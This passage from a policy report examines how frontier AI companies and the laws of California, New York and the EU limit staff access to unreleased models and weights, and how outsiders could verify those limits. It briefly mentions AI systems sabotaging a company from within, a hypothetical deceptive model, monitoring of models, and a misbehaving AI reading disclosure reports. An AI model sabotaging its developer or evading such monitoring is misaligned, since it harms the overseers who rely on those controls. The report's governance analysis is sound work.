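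OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, even outside training and testing. It expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also reduced standing privileges in its research environment.

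Outsiders still couldn't use the 2025 framework to judge whether OpenAI had halted enough of the work, because the framework left OpenAI to specify the Critical standard later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still developing a framework to codify such practices. It called full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star", so they were a goal rather than a promise.

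The August measures control where staff may run Astra and how closely OpenAI watches the model, but they do not establish which researchers may use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has a similar emphasis. Its heading for internal deployment covers alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour, while its heading for external deployment covers protection against misuse. OpenAI may restrict staff misuse in other ways, but in its public texts it treats the model as the main danger inside the company.

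### Google DeepMind's reviews of internal rollouts

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the third, in September 2025, began requiring a safety case review before large-scale internal rollouts, as well as before release, for models that reach certain thresholds. The team has to show that it has identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.

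This promise covers a decision that OpenAI's rules for High biology models leave open, and it requires the review at a useful time, before thousands of employees have the model. But it applies only to large-scale rollouts, so a helpful-only version used by only 50 testers might never need a review, although it could be more dangerous in the wrong hands than a safeguarded model that everyone uses. The company could fix this by also requiring a review whenever staff want to use a version with reduced safeguards.

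The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to the existing Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, considers it an improvement, particularly because of the new levels and a stricter security standard called Level 2+. But the commentary finds the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

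Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it applies protections before models reach specific Critical levels, as part of normal development. This statement describes a cautious practice but isn't evidence of how it works, and outsiders can't tell from it which employees can use a model before it reaches a threshold.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and a fuller version in August. All four may have revised their frameworks since then, so these versions indicate their approaches but may not match current policy.

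Meta's first framework came closest to an access tier for staff. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. If the model would enable an otherwise impossible attack, Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. It would also protect such a model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. These measures limit who may use a model as well as who may copy it. But Meta did not define the core research team, and the commercial condition allowed it to choose weaker security if strong security cost too much.

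The other three made promises that bear less directly on staff. Amazon said it would not deploy a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop motivated non-state attackers from stealing its model Grok. Such an attacker could be a disloyal employee, but xAI's standard does not cover an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service.

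### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, explicitly makes a similar exclusion. The standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company whom a government had recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025, in the same month it first applied the standard, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

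Anthropic counts anyone who can even request access to systems that process weights as a sophisticated insider. In the hypothetical lab, that would include the 20 weight custodians and the 180 researchers, who may request to run code beside the deceptive model's weights. The standard would therefore exclude a fifth of the staff, including everyone best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic explained the change in terms of how the harm would occur. The biological danger behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. The few employees who could steal a model therefore add little to the risk. For the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, Anthropic was worried mainly about an AI system sabotaging the company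 from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

The biological argument works if the thief keeps the model. Suppose one in 100,000 people would misuse a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that reaches a million users would give it to about ten such people, while a theft would give it to the thief and perhaps a few buyers. But if the thief posts the weights online, anyone with enough computers can run them, and the company can't withdraw them the way it can block a jailbreak. One employee could then cause the widespread access that Anthropic feared. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on there being few insiders who would want to publish a model and could get it out.

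Anthropic still has defences against the people in this exclusion. Its two-person rule and outbound limits apply to them more than to anyone else, because other staff can't reach the weights at all. The controls Anthropic describes make insider theft harder, but it doesn't promise that they are strong enough to stop a sophisticated insider.

### The dispute over staff at cloud companies

Some people who can reach Claude's weights don't work for Anthropic, because the company runs its models partly in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This led to a public dispute in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was breaking its own policy.

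Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was supposed to protect model weights against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that these must include a team at one of the cloud companies, acting with an executive's support, that could get physical access to the machines holding the weights. He thought a competent team with that access could extract the weights whatever software Anthropic had installed, and concluded that Anthropic probably did not meet its standard.

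Jason Clinton, a member of Anthropic's security staff, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, and would not discuss specific partnerships.

Clinton's reply shows that Anthropic thinks the standard applies to its partners, but not how the protections would stop the attack Habryka described. The code review and multi-party approval that Anthropic requires of its partners would hinder a single dishonest technician, but would do less against a team whose executive could choose the approvers.

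The dispute also depends on whether a technician at a cloud company counts as a sophisticated insider or as part of a corporate espionage team. The standard requires Anthropic to stop theft by corporate espionage teams, but not by sophisticated insiders. The second reading fits Habryka's case better, since he described a coordinated operation by another company. Neither side published a test of the defences, so the exchange clarified what Anthropic had promised but didn't show whether it kept the promise.

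In October 2024, Anthropic revised its ASL-3 standard to allow different safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, but required a combination of access controls and monitoring. On its feedback platforms, the biological classifiers and their alerts were off for about 50,000 vendors' workers for eleven months. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this gap by reading the policy, and it is hard to reconcile with the requirement for access controls and monitoring.

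### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

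Anthropic's plans for limiting staff access are much weaker than its recommendations for the industry. Besides the AI search of its logs, it plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections or replace them with equally strong ones. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, every frontier developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its AI to do much more catastrophic harm. The argument should account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for staff who might alter a model without permission. The recommendation would cover the people Anthropic excluded from ASL-3, up to the chief executive.

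The recommendation takes effect when AI could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or when AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If models normally advance ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, they would have to advance 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time. Anthropic also requires signs that progress is likely to accelerate further.

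Anthropic may be close to this threshold. The October estimate by METR staff, 1.9 times the earlier rate, is just short of a doubling. Anthropic's interpretation of the definition could therefore determine whether the strictest advice on insiders applies. The company has revised the definition more than once. In July, it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed constant.

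Even if a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic commits to follow its recommendation to the industry only in certain situations. If the company has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their protection or delay its own work.

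Neither situation seems likely soon. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough that clear evidence of a long lead would be hard to get. Strong evidence about every competitor's defences would require companies to reveal far more than they do now about who can use their internal models. Anthropic could avoid the problem by adopting the advice on insiders separately. A two-person rule for helpful-only models, or a limit on the chief executive's permissions, would slow research only slightly and wouldn't depend on what competitors do.

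Anthropic's July revision also narrowed access to its safety information. The company had promised to share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff, but now promises them to at least 200 employees. Other regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information is sensitive enough to need tighter compartments as the company grows. With 200 readers, somebody will still probably notice a false statement about access controls, provided the readers don't all work for the managers who wrote it. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously and have a choice of recipients. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

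## What laws require and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's staff can report a broken promise, but the company can also change the promise, as it did in July. It can't change the laws of California, New York and the European Union, which all regulate the internal use of frontier models to some extent. None of these laws limits how many employees may use an unreleased model or requires a company to publish how many do.

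### California gives companies' own rules legal force

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. According to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must publish a framework that describes how it handles ten subjects. These include how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties" and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

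The company only has to describe its approach. As Maheshwari and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for the plan, so a company could give all its staff a helpful-only model and still meet this duty by honestly describing the arrangement.

The company must then comply with its framework. If the framework includes a two-person rule for copying weights, ignoring the rule would break the law. The company could drop the rule, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could apply to the separate documents in which Anthropic describes its approvals. A company that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments it could violate, so the law gives cautious lawyers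 a reason to keep access rules vague.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company this large. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The roughly 50,000 people who used Anthropic's models without biological classifiers mostly worked for outside vendors, so this change excludes many of the people who could have noticed such a gap.

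The amended bill also keeps companies' assessments of internal use out of public view. Companies send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office may show the summaries only to staff with "a specific need to know", a limit the law does not impose on the companies.

Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company whose model was stolen would therefore not have to report the theft on this ground until someone was hurt. The case of the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview doesn't seem to qualify either, because they never accessed its weights and no harm is known to have followed.

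### New York's version adds a regulator

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Companies will also have to submit confidential quarterly summaries about internal use.

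The main difference for staff access may be the regulator. The amendment published by the New York State Senate creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that implements the law and can make rules. If its powers extend that far, the office could require every quarterly summary to include the number of people at each access tier, without a new law.

### Europe's code covers access to weights in detail

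The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice or by showing compliance in another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

The code is much more specific about access than the American laws. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories authorise only the people and software that need access to an unreleased model's weights, and recheck these permissions at least every six months. They keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights. They also limit how many people can access the weights through interfaces that lack protections such as output limits. A signatory may replace any of these measures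 with another that achieves the same aim, if it explains why.

Signatories also run background checks on anyone who has, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control this access. In the hypothetical lab, the checks cover the 20 weight custodians and the 180 researchers, but not the 50 testers, who can ask a helpful-only model about pathogens without having access to its weights. The code lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safety measure, but doesn't require it. Its provisions on helpful-only versions are meant to ensure that evaluators get them.

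Six months is a long time between checks at a company that moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about five months. The code also lets the company decide which attackers its security should stop. The company must include insiders, but the code doesn't specify how capable they are, so it is unclear whether the code would allow Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

The code is stricter than California law about theft. Signatories must report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, even if no one was injured.

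### Does the AI Act apply to a model that never leaves the company?

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include a company's own use. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to providers and users elsewhere if the output is used in the EU. An American company might therefore come under the Act if engineers in its Dublin office worked with an unreleased model, or received code that the model had written in California.

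The Act also has two exceptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the other covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service. An AI company could argue that an internal model which writes training code is part of its research. A regulator could answer that the model already does paid engineers' work every day, which is ordinary use. Both descriptions are accurate, so the outcome depends on how strictly a court reads "solely" and when it thinks service begins. Pistillo argues that the exceptions and the broader rules are compatible if each is given its most plausible meaning.

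Even if the Act applies, the EU's AI Office would learn little about a model that stays internal. Signatories must send it a detailed report on a model by the time they put it on the market. If a model never reaches the market, as Anthropic plans for its Model 2, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the developer's general framework.

### Gaps in the laws on internal use

Kwon and Casper analysed these laws in January 2026, before New York settled its final text. They found that the American laws require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results, so a lab with 600 users could call its use a limited trial.

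Internal models also change between reports. Suppose the lab assesses its new model in January with 50 users, opens it to 600 in February and connects it to the training system in March. Each company decides which changes are important enough to require an earlier update, so regulators might learn of these changes only in the next quarterly summary, which would not include the underlying access lists or test data.

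Regulators also have trouble asking for more information, because they can't request details about a model they don't know exists. The version of the RAISE Act that Kwon and Casper studied would help a little by requiring large developers to register with the state every two years, but the register would identify only the companies, not their internal models.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers. Its ban on deploying models without complying would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper see no way to enforce it against a purely internal model. The bill could also give more people access to the weights, because officials could receive a copy. Those officials would need the same controls as the company's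 custodians.

### What an outsider would need to see

An outsider needs at least the four kinds of evidence in the table to verify a company's access tiers. The examples come from the hypothetical lab, and the figures in the last three rows are invented.

| Evidence | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People at each tier | 600 can use the new model, 50 can request the helpful-only version and 20 can request a copy of the weights | It may omit contractors, agents and people who could remove refusals by fine-tuning |
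| Exceptions | Custodians used the emergency override three times in 300 requests | The lab may have turned regular exceptions into a new role |
| Overdue reviews | 2% of permissions are past their review date | Managers may have approved the other 98% in bulk |
| Test results | Approvers refused nine of ten planted requests | The planted requests may have been easy to spot |

The 50 testers have just-in-time access, so fewer than three of them can use the helpful-only model on an average day. The lab could truthfully report either number as the number of people with access. An outsider needs both to know how many accounts an attacker could target and how many of those would work immediately.

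An outside auditor also has to test some of the figures. Suppose 50 of the lab's 1,000 staff have access they shouldn't have. An auditor who checks 30 accounts at random has about a 21% chance of missing all 50, and one who checks 60 has about a 4% chance. The auditor should choose the accounts and try to use the model from each one instead of just reading the access list.

### Disclosure, risk reports and internal audit

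Three proposals would each provide part of this evidence. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose more about their internal models, some of it publicly. Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single risk report for regulators that would satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors examine a company's controls and report directly to its board, as they already do at banks and listed companies.

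| | Charnock and colleagues | Maheshwari and colleagues | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | The public, with details for regulators and trusted reviewers | Regulators | The board |
| Evidence on staff access | Approximate numbers, seniority and tiers | Criteria and numbers for each form of access, and for models with reduced safeguards | Whether the controls on unreleased models work |
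| Timing | Every 90 days, or after a significant change | Every quarter, and within 14 days if a change undermines the safety argument | Usually yearly, with extra reviews after incidents |
| Who gathers the evidence | The company | The company | Auditors independent of the teams they examine |

Charnock and colleagues would accept four priority disclosures if companies found the full list too burdensome. These mostly concern what models can do and how companies supervise them, and staff access is not among them. A company could therefore make all four disclosures without revealing whether ten people or 10,000 can use its helpful-only model.

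The report by Maheshwari and colleagues is the most useful of the three for checking tiers. It treats access limits as part of a larger argument about whether an insider has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. The argument about means weakens as models improve, so the larger argument depends more on opportunity, and therefore on access controls that the company regularly tests. A company that leaves out a type of evidence should explain why, because otherwise a regulator can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

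Both kinds of report depend on the company's honesty. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could embarrass them later. That risk deters companies only if false statements are eventually exposed, and false statements about staff access often may not be.

Auditors can test the controls directly. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the need with the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had failed to fix known flaws. They favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Purely internal audits can look like "marking one's own homework", while outside firms need access to secrets and may also want to sell the company other services. In the mixed arrangement, only the chief auditor might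 see the most sensitive material.

An annual audit is probably enough for rules about who approves access, because they change slowly. It is too infrequent for the access lists themselves, which software could check every day. A board could also learn from the audit that half the permissions are overdue for review and keep this from the public. The audit would be more useful if the company had to send the results on access controls to the regulator with its quarterly summary.

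### Would disclosure help attackers and competitors?

A report that describes how a company vets staff, what its monitors look for and which roles can reach the weights could help someone steal a model. Maheshwari and colleagues compare such details to the results of penetration tests (break-in attempts by hired hackers), which companies rarely publish. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read the report. Competitors could benefit too, since a sudden increase in the number of people using an internal model suggests that it is good.

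Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may stop looking closely at their own practices if they have to publish what they find. A company with weak controls could also point to a competitor with weaker ones as a reason not to improve.

Confidential submission to regulators addresses most of these objections. Maheshwari and colleagues propose putting everything about insiders in a separate annex for regulators. California already exempts reports on internal use from its public records law and lets companies redact published documents if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. However, attackers could then steal the information from the regulator too, and the regulator needs staff who can judge what they receive.

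Confidentiality is a weak reason to hide every number. An attacker gains little from learning that 20 people can request the weights, because the number doesn't identify them. The share of overdue reviews is also fairly safe to publish once the company has dealt with the backlog. Companies could publish these two figures and keep the criteria, names and monitoring details for the annex.

### How far outside review has gone

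METR has gone further in checking claims about internal models than any regulator is known to have. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought some of the supporting arguments were weak.

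The review is a useful test of whether outsiders can judge what a company keeps secret. METR saw all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It found that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

The questions also brought out facts that were missing from the report. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for harmful incentives, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check by hand and found that the unscanned environments didn't seem more worrying than the others, which removed much of METR's doubt. A reviewer of access tiers would need to ask similar questions, such as which accounts the last review missed.

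METR has since carried out the first assessment of internal deployment across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to Charnock and colleagues. But METR's published work on these companies mostly covers what models might do on their own. No outside reviewer has published a check of how many employees can use an unreleased model, or whether they need to.

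Evaluators who work inside a company could check access limits more easily than reviewers who receive documents. METR staff have spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of its research, and the company has committed to bringing in independent evaluators with unusually deep access. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could pick accounts at random, compare their permissions with their holders' current projects, and try a login that should fail.

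For this work, the evaluator needs permission to read the access lists and logs, but not to change them or copy weights, so the evaluator's account need not become a valuable target. The evaluator also needs the right to report a serious failure to a regulator without the company's consent. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review and didn't use it, but a company with something to hide would have more reason to use one.
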